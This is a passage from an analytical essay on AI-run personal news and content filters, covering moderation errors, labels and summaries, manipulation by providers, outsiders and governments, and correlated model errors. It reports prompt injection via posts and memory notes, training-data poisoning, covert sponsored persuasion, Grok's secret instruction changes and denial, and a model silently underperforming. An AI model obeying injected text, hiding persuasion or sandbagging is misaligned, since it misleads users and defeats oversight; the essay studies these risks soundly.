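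Explaining the distinction helped some models and made others worse, and it changed the reasons all of them gave. When the prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of "camaraderie" or "pride", the models began using those words in their reasons. Terms from that definition appeared even when a model had judged the post derogatory. A filter's stated reasons could mislead its user in the same way. If someone tells Bouncer to hide "arrogance" and it explains that a post was arrogant, the explanation may do little more than repeat the user's own word.

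Classifiers that rely on particular words also miss abuse that doesn't use them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five too often missed hatred expressed through hints or stereotypes, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and they also wrongly flagged people arguing against hatred. The services often treated the mere mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of hate speech. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), two language models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

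Sabadin and colleagues argue that both kinds of error happen because the systems respond to how a message looks instead of what it does. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is a warning sign of grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but an older sibling might send the same words about a surprise present. A filter that sees one message at a time can't tell these apart. They also tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that looked alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated them less well than a native speaker would. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for an online safety company, which has an interest in finding existing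 systems inadequate, but the fault they describe matches what the independent audits found.

If a model mistakes the dialect of a user's friends for abuse, changing the filter's strictness can't fix the problem. A stricter setting will hide more of the friends' messages, and a more lenient one will let through more of the abuse aimed at the user. The user needs a model that can tell the dialect from abuse.

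### How far models disagree about the same post

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, built from a fixed set of parts so that the same hostile phrase could target any of 125 groups. Each system scored each sentence from 0 to 1. For hostile sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 with the service from Mistral, a French AI company. For sentences that praised members of the "alt-right", a far-right movement, Mistral's service averaged 0.96 and GPT-4o averaged zero, seemingly because Mistral's score depended on the group named and GPT-4o's on the praise.

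A score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every system, so these gaps overstate how often two filters would make different decisions. The sentences were also artificial, and the models date from 2024. On the real posts from Bluesky, newer models mostly agreed. When Majumdar and colleagues compared Gemma 4 with Qwen 3.5 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, agreement was 0.78 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, and higher on the other posts. Models that agree may still share a mistake. When the models disagreed, two of the researchers judged which had made the better decision, and their own agreement was only 0.27.

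Such borderline posts create a fairness problem for a platform, because it has to apply one rule to everybody. A personal filter only has to suit its user, who can decide a borderline case by looking at the post. But people install filters to avoid looking at the posts that the filter would have hidden.

Making the filter more like its user would also change its decisions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that when researchers gave the same model different political personas, the personas disagreed on between 20% and 96% of items, depending on the model and the material. A single dissenting persona was enough for an item to count, so the upper figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Still, a filter that imitates a partisan user will probably judge abuse as a partisan would, and be less likely to recognise abuse from the user's own side.

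A filter's decisions can also change without its user changing anything. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how AI models handled requests on contested subjects and found changes over time that the companies hadn't documented. It also found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests, while its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. The study measured refusals to answer, not decisions to hide posts, but a filter built on such a model could change in the same way.

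### What a label does to everything without one

Labels avoid the main problem with hiding, since the post stays on the screen and the reader can disagree with the label. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts instead of hiding them, and letting the user decide whether to look. However, labels also affect how people read unlabelled posts.

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans 12 true headlines and 12 invented ones. For some participants, six of the invented headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. The warning made people somewhat less likely to believe those six. But the same participants found the headlines without warnings, including the other six invented ones, somewhat more accurate than people who saw no warnings at all did. The researchers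 call this the implied truth effect. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, putting warnings on some headlines also made participants more willing to share the unlabelled ones.

The inference isn't foolish. Suppose that half of all headlines are false and that fact-checkers never make mistakes. If a reader thinks they have checked a share c of the headlines, and they put warnings on the false ones, then

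chance that an unlabelled headline is true = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)).

If fact-checkers have reached 20% of headlines, an unlabelled headline has a 56% chance of being true, only slightly better than a coin toss. But a reader who wrongly believes they have checked 80% will be 83% confident that it is true.

A personal filter makes that mistake more tempting because it reads everything, so its user may reasonably assume that c is 1 and that any headline without a warning is true. But the filter can't always check what it reads. If it detects only half of the false headlines, an unlabelled one has a 67% chance of being true, and if it detects a fifth, the chance is back to 56%. The user can't work out this chance without knowing how often the filter misses false headlines.

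In the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues labelled some true headlines "TRUE". The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, presumably because readers could now tell that unlabelled headlines hadn't been checked. A personal filter could copy this by marking the claims it had confirmed and those it couldn't check. It would have to mark them correctly, and a page covered in marks would be tiring to read.

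### When the fact-checker is an AI model

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested labels written by a language model. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants also saw a fact-check of each headline by ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5), others saw fact-checks written by people, and a comparison group saw none.

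ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines and poor at recognising true ones.

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't raise it, and their estimated effect was slightly negative. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them. Perhaps readers who had seen ChatGPT confidently reject so many headlines took its uncertainty as a sign that a headline was true, which would be another form of the implied truth effect.

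Half the headlines in this experiment were false, which made ChatGPT's warnings more reliable than they would be in a feed with fewer false headlines. If only 5% of the headlines in someone's feed were false and the model performed as it did here, then out of 1,000 headlines it would reject 45 of the 50 false ones and 190 of the 950 true ones. Only 45 of its 235 warnings, or 19%, would be right, and a reader who trusted them would disbelieve about four times as many true headlines as false ones.

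Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts. About half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. Those who opened a verdict were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly rejected. The choices weren't randomly assigned, so this may reflect the kind of person who asks for a fact-check, or the headlines they were already inclined to believe.

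GPT-3.5 couldn't look up recent events, which is probably why it was unsure about so many true headlines. A current model that can search the web should make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But people may not respond any better to the mistakes that remain, and may even question them less if the labels are nearly always right.

The success of the human fact-checks shows that accurate labels can help. So does evidence from Community Notes, the system through which X's users add corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* that a post gets 46% fewer reposts after a note appears. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note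 appeared. A personal filter would have the advantage that it could act before its user saw the post.

In July 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes as well, but human raters still decide which notes are shown. This addresses the slow pace of writing notes and keeps an outside check on their quality. A private filter that writes labels for one person has no such check, because nobody else sees the labels or can point out when they are wrong.

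### Summaries that replace the story

If a filter labels an item, the reader can compare the filter's opinion with the original, but a summary takes the original out of view. The reader then sees nothing to distinguish a mistake in the summary from the accurate text around it.

For its February 2025 report, *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. Journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC material, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the article or didn't appear in it. In one case, Gemini said that Britain's National Health Service advises people not to use vaping to quit smoking, when the service recommends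 it.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to repeat the exercise on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

| Type of problem | Share of answers |
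|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources (missing, misleading or wrong) | 31% |
| Major inaccuracy, including invented or outdated details | 20% |

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources. The broadcasters' own journalists rated the answers, and the broadcasters have a stake in the outcome because assistants use their work and compete for their audience. The assistants have also changed several times since then.

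The audits tested a harder task than most summarising. An assistant that answers a question about the news has to find reports, choose among them and combine them, whereas a filter that shortens one article already has the text, so many of the sourcing problems couldn't arise. The BBC's findings on quotations and numbers are more relevant, because the assistants could consult the material they were reporting. If a filter made major errors in 4% of its summaries, a fifth of the rate in the European audit, someone who read 25 summaries a day would still see one with a major error each day on average.

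These audits mostly counted errors in answers, but a summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is correct. For example, a two-line summary of an article may say that a drug helped patients but omit that its maker paid for the trial. The reader then has the same problem as the person who saw three favourable reports out of ten, but within a single story.

Even slight compression can change the meaning of a story, as Apple's news summaries showed. In late 2024 Apple's phones began combining news alerts into short AI-written summaries, which appeared under the publisher's name. One, attributed to the *New York Times*, read "Netanyahu arrested", but the story was about the International Criminal Court issuing a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Another, attributed to the BBC, falsely reported that the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare had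 shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

The BBC could tell that the alert was false because it knew what it had published. Someone reading the alert on a locked phone could check it against the BBC's own report, which was still one tap away. If a filter had summarised the report too, the reader would have been comparing two summaries from the same filter.

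## Who could steer a person through the filter?

A filter might mistake a joke for abuse by accident, which benefits nobody, but somebody could also make it hide, label or rewrite things on purpose. Miessler (2023), in *Our Personal AI Assistants Will Soon be Our Interfaces to the World*, expected marketers and propagandists to target people's AI assistants rather than the people themselves. Miessler also argued that whoever controls a person's assistant will control the person to much the same degree. That is probably too strong, but a manipulator could achieve far more with the same effort under full delegation than they can now.

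### One change alters every source

Suppose a company wants to stop someone from hearing that its product is unsafe. The person follows five news sources, and each has a 50% chance of covering the story. If the sources decide independently, the chance that the person misses it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3%.

The chance that the person misses the story rises to 6% if the company persuades one source to drop it, and to 100% if the company gets the person's filter to drop it, however many sources cover the story. Real news sources copy one another, which changes the starting figure and the 6% but not the 100%.

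Tampering with a newspaper is also easier to catch than tampering with a filter. The other four sources may still carry the story, and every reader gets the same paper, so one well-informed reader can warn the rest. A filter shows each user something different, in private. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that the provider of a hosted model can change its behaviour at will, even for particular users only.

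People also treat agreement between sources as evidence. If five outlets describe a protest as violent, a reader has more reason to believe it than if only one does. But if one filter summarises all five articles, a single change to its instructions could create that agreement, and the reader would have no unfiltered article to compare with the summaries.

A social media feed falls somewhere in between. X can change what all its users see on X, but they can still read about the same events elsewhere.

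### How far an AI model can move an opinion

Controlling what people see doesn't guarantee control over what they think. The largest experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of the difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, covering 707 political issues. The researchers told the model to persuade the person of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

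People who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points more than people who had no such conversation. The effect was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and about 9 for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. These effects are much larger than the 2 degrees found in the experiment that reranked X, but the two aren't directly comparable, because participants here had agreed to discuss one issue with a determined persuader and gave their opinion immediately afterwards.

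A filter mostly shows people things to read, so a better guide is what happened when participants read a 200-word message instead. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than its written message, or 41% more, so the message must have moved people by about

2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 points.

The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 6.9 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. If the effect of a written message fades at the same rate, about 3 points would be left.

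The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This weakens the common worry that a filter would be dangerous mainly because it has so much information about its user. However, the models in the study had only a person's initial opinion, their explanation of it and some basic facts such as age and party, whereas a filter might have a record of years of someone's reading.

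More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points. In those conditions, about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the study.

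The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. One model, when told to make things up, produced more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. This matters because a filter can mislead people by selecting true claims that others have written, though nobody has tested how persuasive that would be.

Building a persuasive system is also fairly cheap. The researchers had a second model choose the most promising of at least twelve possible replies from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build such a system, but it would still need people to listen, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will sit through long political conversations with an AI model unless they are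 paid. A filter wouldn't face that obstacle, because its user already reads whatever it displays.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro that examined people's choices as well as their opinions. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some chatted with a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt or false urgency, to achieve a hidden goal. Others chatted with a model that had a hidden goal but was not told to use those tactics. The rest read a set of cards.

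The chats changed beliefs about policies and investments more than the cards did, and more people staked bonus money on their investment plan after a chat. Telling the model to manipulate made no detectable difference on policy. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model was least effective on health. When it wasn't told to manipulate, it strengthened people's existing preferences for a supplement less often than the cards did. Results also differed between countries.

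The cards favoured one side, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to a slanted selection, not the effect of the selection itself, which is the part most like a filter. Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its success. Someone who checked a filter's summaries for scare tactics might therefore miss the most effective manipulation.

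### The provider

The provider can steer users most easily, because it can change the model or its instructions at any time. Advertising gives it a financial reason to do so. ChatGPT began showing ads in early 2026, and by the end of August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries. A language model infers from several messages what the user wants, and the system then auctions the ad space, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

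OpenAI has promised that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers. A filter's provider could keep ads separate in the same way, and a labelled ad beside the feed would be a fairly minor nuisance. It would be more serious if advertisers could pay to change which items the filter showed or how it described them.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what such payments might buy. The researchers asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

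| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
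| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Without a warning, only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias. The difference in people's choices with the warning and labels could easily be due to chance.

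Placing sponsored books first had little effect, but describing them persuasively had a large one. A filter that rewrites or summarises is therefore probably more open to commercial abuse than one that only reorders. The stakes were low, since most people don't much mind which of several books they get. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the book, people the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their book about as often as the others. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5 percentage points fewer of them kept it.

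Users may be able to defend themselves against some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The request is easy to add to a shopping question, but a filter works without being asked, on items its user doesn't know about. The user could make it a standing request, but a dishonest provider could ignore it.

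A provider may also have political preferences, and Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, shows how quickly those could reach users. In February 2025, someone at xAI told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A biased filter could follow the same kind of instruction. Users found this one because xAI let people read Grok's instructions, and the company then removed it. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who hadn't asked for approval, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

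In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries or the name of a streaming service. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, this time by someone who had bypassed its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, add more checks and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. When CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok said no, so a user who suspects a filter can't be sure by asking it.

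The changes to Grok that summer were deliberate. According to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would fix the answer by morning, and Grok then named low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's. Fortune (2025) reported that new instructions in July told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased.

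The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under its successive instructions to test their effect. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This suggests that much of the slant came from a few sentences of instructions, which take little effort to change.

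Publishing the instructions is a useful but incomplete defence, because a provider can also train a preference into the model or write separate software that recognises certain subjects and handles them differently. Rescorla notes that such software needn't affect the model's general quality, so ordinary tests might not detect it. Apple and Meta run some of their AI systems on hardware that can prove which software is running. This hardware is mainly meant to keep users' data private, and it can't prove that a secret model gives correct results.

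A trustworthy provider can also change hands. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) describes how someone might buy a company that makes AI companions and quietly use them to influence people who had already befriended them. The same could happen with a filter, whose new owners would inherit the trust that the old owners had earned through years of honest filtering.

### Outsiders who write for the filter

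An outsider who can't change a filter's policy directly can try to steer the filter by placing instructions in a post, email or web page that it reads. This attack, called prompt injection, works because an AI model receives the user's instructions and the material to be processed as a single stream of text, and can confuse the two. In Rescorla's example, a paper contains a sentence telling the model to give the paper top marks. An attacker can often hide such text from human readers.

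Filters are especially exposed to prompt injection because their main job is to read what strangers have written. An injected instruction might get a post past the filter or change how the filter summarises it. If the software judges each post separately and keeps no memory between posts, the instruction can affect only the post that contains it. If it judges fifty posts together, one of them might affect how it treats the rest.

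Memory makes an outsider's influence last longer. Many assistants keep notes about their users, and an outsider might get a false note added, such as a claim that the user trusts a particular company. The filter could then favour that company for months after the user had deleted the message that planted the note. Some products let people read and delete these notes, but this only helps people who check them.

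Outsiders can also try to influence a model through its training data. According to Rescorla, Russia has done this with a network of sites called Pravda, which publishes large amounts of material for AI companies to collect. Developers try to remove such material, but they have no complete list of true statements to check it against. A small amount of planted material may be enough for some purposes. Rescorla cites an attack that needed only 250 documents, although it just made models produce gibberish when the input contained a certain phrase. Changing a model's answers about a war would probably be harder.

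No known method prevents prompt injection completely. The best current advice is to assume that the model will sometimes misbehave and to limit the harm it can do. That works fairly well for an AI system that books flights, because it can ask for permission before spending money. It works less well for a filter, which does harm by hiding or changing things and would be useless if it asked for permission each time.

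### What models do with altered evidence

An outsider may not need to trick the model if it faithfully passes on false material. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about the positions of German and Dutch parties in the 2025 elections. For each question, it supplied a passage based on the party's official statement, then altered that passage in five ways.

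They scored each answer on whether it represented the evidence accurately, avoided taking sides, and expressed a suitable amount of certainty. The table gives the average scores for Germany.

| Evidence the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original passage | 97% |
| The passage hidden among four similar but irrelevant ones | within 1 point of 97% |
| The position of a party with very different views, in place of the real one | within 1 point of 97% |
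| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague version of the passage | 85% |
| The passage plus another that contradicted it | 80% |

The high score in the third row shouldn't reassure a filter's user, because an answer counted as accurate if it matched the evidence supplied. The score means that the models usually reported the false position as the party's own. A good summariser should do this with an honest source, but it also means that someone who can get a false document in front of the filter can probably get its contents to the user.

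The models did worst with contradictory passages. In the German tests, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever passage came first and didn't mention the disagreement, though the Dutch tests didn't show this preference. A person who saw only the model's answer might not learn that the passages conflicted, so an outsider could conceal a true report by adding a false one.

When the researchers removed the evidence, GPT-5.4 declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually responded that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered anyway using information from their training. These answers were correct 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen, but they would become less reliable as parties changed their positions.

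The models also toned down strong political language without being told to, especially language from the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. A voter who met these parties only through summaries might think them more moderate than they are. The size of the effect is uncertain because other AI models judged all the answers, without human checks, and disagreed most about this point. Peters and colleagues also caution that real searches can combine several kinds of bad evidence.

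### Governments

A government that wants to suppress a story in the press has to pressure many editors, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. If most people used one of three filters, the government could order just those three providers to hide the story. China's rules for public AI services, in force since 2023, already require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and some Chinese models refuse to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

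When a chatbot refuses to answer, the user can at least tell that a topic is off limits. If a filter removed every mention of the massacre, a young user might never learn that it happened. A filter could also promote a story by moving a ministry's announcements up the feed or leaving criticism out of summaries.

Governments could also demand the filter's records. Rescorla recounts that in a lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 20 million chat logs. That dispute was between companies, but it shows how much information a single order can require a company to hand over. A filter's records could list everything a person had seen and how they reacted. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that such detailed knowledge of individuals would be very valuable to a would-be dictator.

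The defences are mostly legal. A provider can challenge an order in court or publish the number of orders it receives, unless the law forbids it. People can choose a provider based in another country, though their own government might block it. Running a model on one's own computer would protect it from later orders to the provider, but would not undo what the developer had already trained it to avoid.

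### The model itself

A filter can also lean in a direction that nobody chose. Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination moved left while its owner was trying to push it right, and earlier versions told some users that Musk spread lies. If xAI couldn't fully control the slant of answers that anyone could read, a provider may have even more trouble controlling the slant of decisions about what to hide, which hardly anyone sees.

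More worryingly, a model might do its job differently without telling anyone. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had silently done worse work on some tasks. A filter that worked less carefully on one subject might let more misleading posts through, and the feed would still look ordinary to its user.

Developers test for some of these problems before releasing a model. According to King, Google has added an exploratory warning threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. The threshold concerns direct conversations between people and AI models. A system could pass a test of what it says to people and still leave out important things when it filters for them.

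### Would users find out and leave?

The usual answer to all four risks is that a dishonest filter would lose its users. Lazar and Cuéllar agree that the danger would be much smaller if people could easily switch between AI agents. But they doubt that a market with that choice would last without deliberate support, because large technology companies have often bought their competitors.

Under full delegation, users might also never see a reason to switch providers, because their filter could hide complaints about itself. Someone who switched every January, with or without a reason, would avoid this problem, since a new filter would have no obvious motive to hide complaints about the old one. But switching wouldn't help much against a government order that applied to every company, or against false documents that every model had read.

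People exposed Grok's changes quickly, in some cases within a day. But the changes were crude, Grok posts many of its answers in public, and anyone could read its instructions. Nobody knows how many subtler changes to AI systems have gone unnoticed.

The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people the manipulator targets. Suppose that one affected user in 10,000 would notice something wrong and manage to prove it. If a provider altered what 100,000 users saw, the chance that none of them exposed it would be

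0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. If it altered what only 100 users saw, the chance would be

0.9999¹⁰⁰ = 0.99.

Someone who manipulated many people through their filters would risk being caught even if hardly anyone could detect it, but someone who targeted only a few judges or journalists would probably get away with it. The odds of a person noticing are unknown, but they would fall if most people let a filter choose everything they see, because fewer people would have anything to compare it with.

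### Don't platforms already have this power?

Platforms already choose what billions of people see, and X's algorithm has measurably changed some users' opinions. For someone who gets most of their news from X, a filter run by a different company might reduce the danger of being steered, because it could remove some of what X promotes. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to filtering a single feed.

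Relying on one filter for everything concentrates the risk of manipulation, even if the filter is no more likely to be corrupt than any other source. Suppose one person uses ten independent sources, each with a 5% chance of being corrupt in a given year, and another sees everything through one filter with the same 5% chance. On average, manipulation affects 5% of what each person sees. But the first person has a 91% chance of having at least nine honest sources, which might contradict a corrupt one, and the chance that all ten are corrupt is about one in ten trillion. The second person has a one in twenty chance that everything they see is open to manipulation.

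A careful provider might be safer than the average source. If its chance of corruption were 1%, the filter's user would face less manipulation on average than the person with ten sources. But if the filter were corrupted, its user would have no other source to correct it. A filter with millions of users would also attract far more attempts to corrupt it than an ordinary newspaper does.

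## Would different people's filters miss the same things?

Someone whose filter hides an important story may still hear about it from a friend in person, where the filter can't block it. But this helps only if the friend's own filter let the story through.

### Five friends and one missed story

Suppose five friends each use a filter that misses 10% of the items that matter to all of them. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss the same item is

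0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of important items are of a kind that every filter misses, and that each filter misses the rest independently, at a rate of about 5.3%. Each filter still misses 10% overall, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10. But the chance that all five miss an item is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ = 0.0500004,

or about one in 20.

| Number of friends | All miss it, if mistakes are independent | All miss it, if 5% of items defeat every filter |
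|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00004% |

Each extra friend cuts joint misses by 90% in the middle column, but in the last column a third friend hardly helps and a fifth doesn't help at all. In the independent case, if one person's filter misses an item, one of the other four almost certainly saw it. In the other case, the chance is only about half. Testing a single filter can't show which case applies, because every filter misses 10% in both.

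A blind spot is a kind of item that a filter regularly misses. Different models have correlated errors when they get the same items wrong more often than they would by chance.

The 5% is invented, but a real figure is close. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 AI models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2% (margin of error 3.0% to 8.1%). Some of those 17 may have a mistake in the answer key, but the models also all failed the same 13 of 298 problems in a harder set. A statistical model based on how often pairs of AI models failed together predicted only half as many problems that all the models would fail in the first set. Most studies compare models in pairs, so they may understate how often all models fail together.

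One possible cause is shared training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that systems built from shared components tend to fail the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how this can happen even if each model is accurate overall. Suppose one post in 1,000 uses a certain dialect, and five companies train their models on the same 1,000 random posts. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the sample contains no posts in that dialect, in which case none of the five models can learn it. If each company had collected its own 1,000 random posts, the chance that all five samples lacked the dialect would be 0.7% (0.37⁵). Real training sets are vastly larger, so the gaps would involve things much rarer than this dialect.

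Cohen and colleagues distinguish this from mistakes caused by randomness in training. Training a second model on the same data can fix those mistakes, but it can't supply an example missing from the data.

### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

In a monoculture, many people rely on the same model, or on models that make similar mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can lead to worse decisions overall even when the shared model is better than what people used before, which is the usual argument for accepting monoculture.

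In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. However accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally choose, even though both would do better if neither used it. The proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each one's first choice is better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

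Here is an example built on their model. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (In both cases rankings vary randomly around the true order. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm.)

| | Average value of firm 1's hire | Average value of firm 2's hire |
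|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgment | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both use it, and both end up slightly worse off than before. The firm that hires second gets the second choice from the same ranking, which may be wrong, whereas its own ranking would have given it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

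The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Readers don't compete for articles as firms compete for staff, so this reassurance may not carry over to filters. Suppose the five friends all switch to one new filter that misses only 6% of important items. Each of them now sees more than before, and each was right to switch if they cared only about their own feed. But 6% of important items now reach none of them, whereas with independent filters only one in 100,000 would have been missed by all five. The shared filter would have to be nearly perfect to match five independent ones.

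A shared filter needn't run on a single model, though. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reports hiring simulations in which a shared tool that combined many algorithms did best, firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms sharing one ordinary algorithm did worst. A filter's provider could also combine models, but the benefit depends on the models making different mistakes.

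### How often AI models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this using AI models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

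| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

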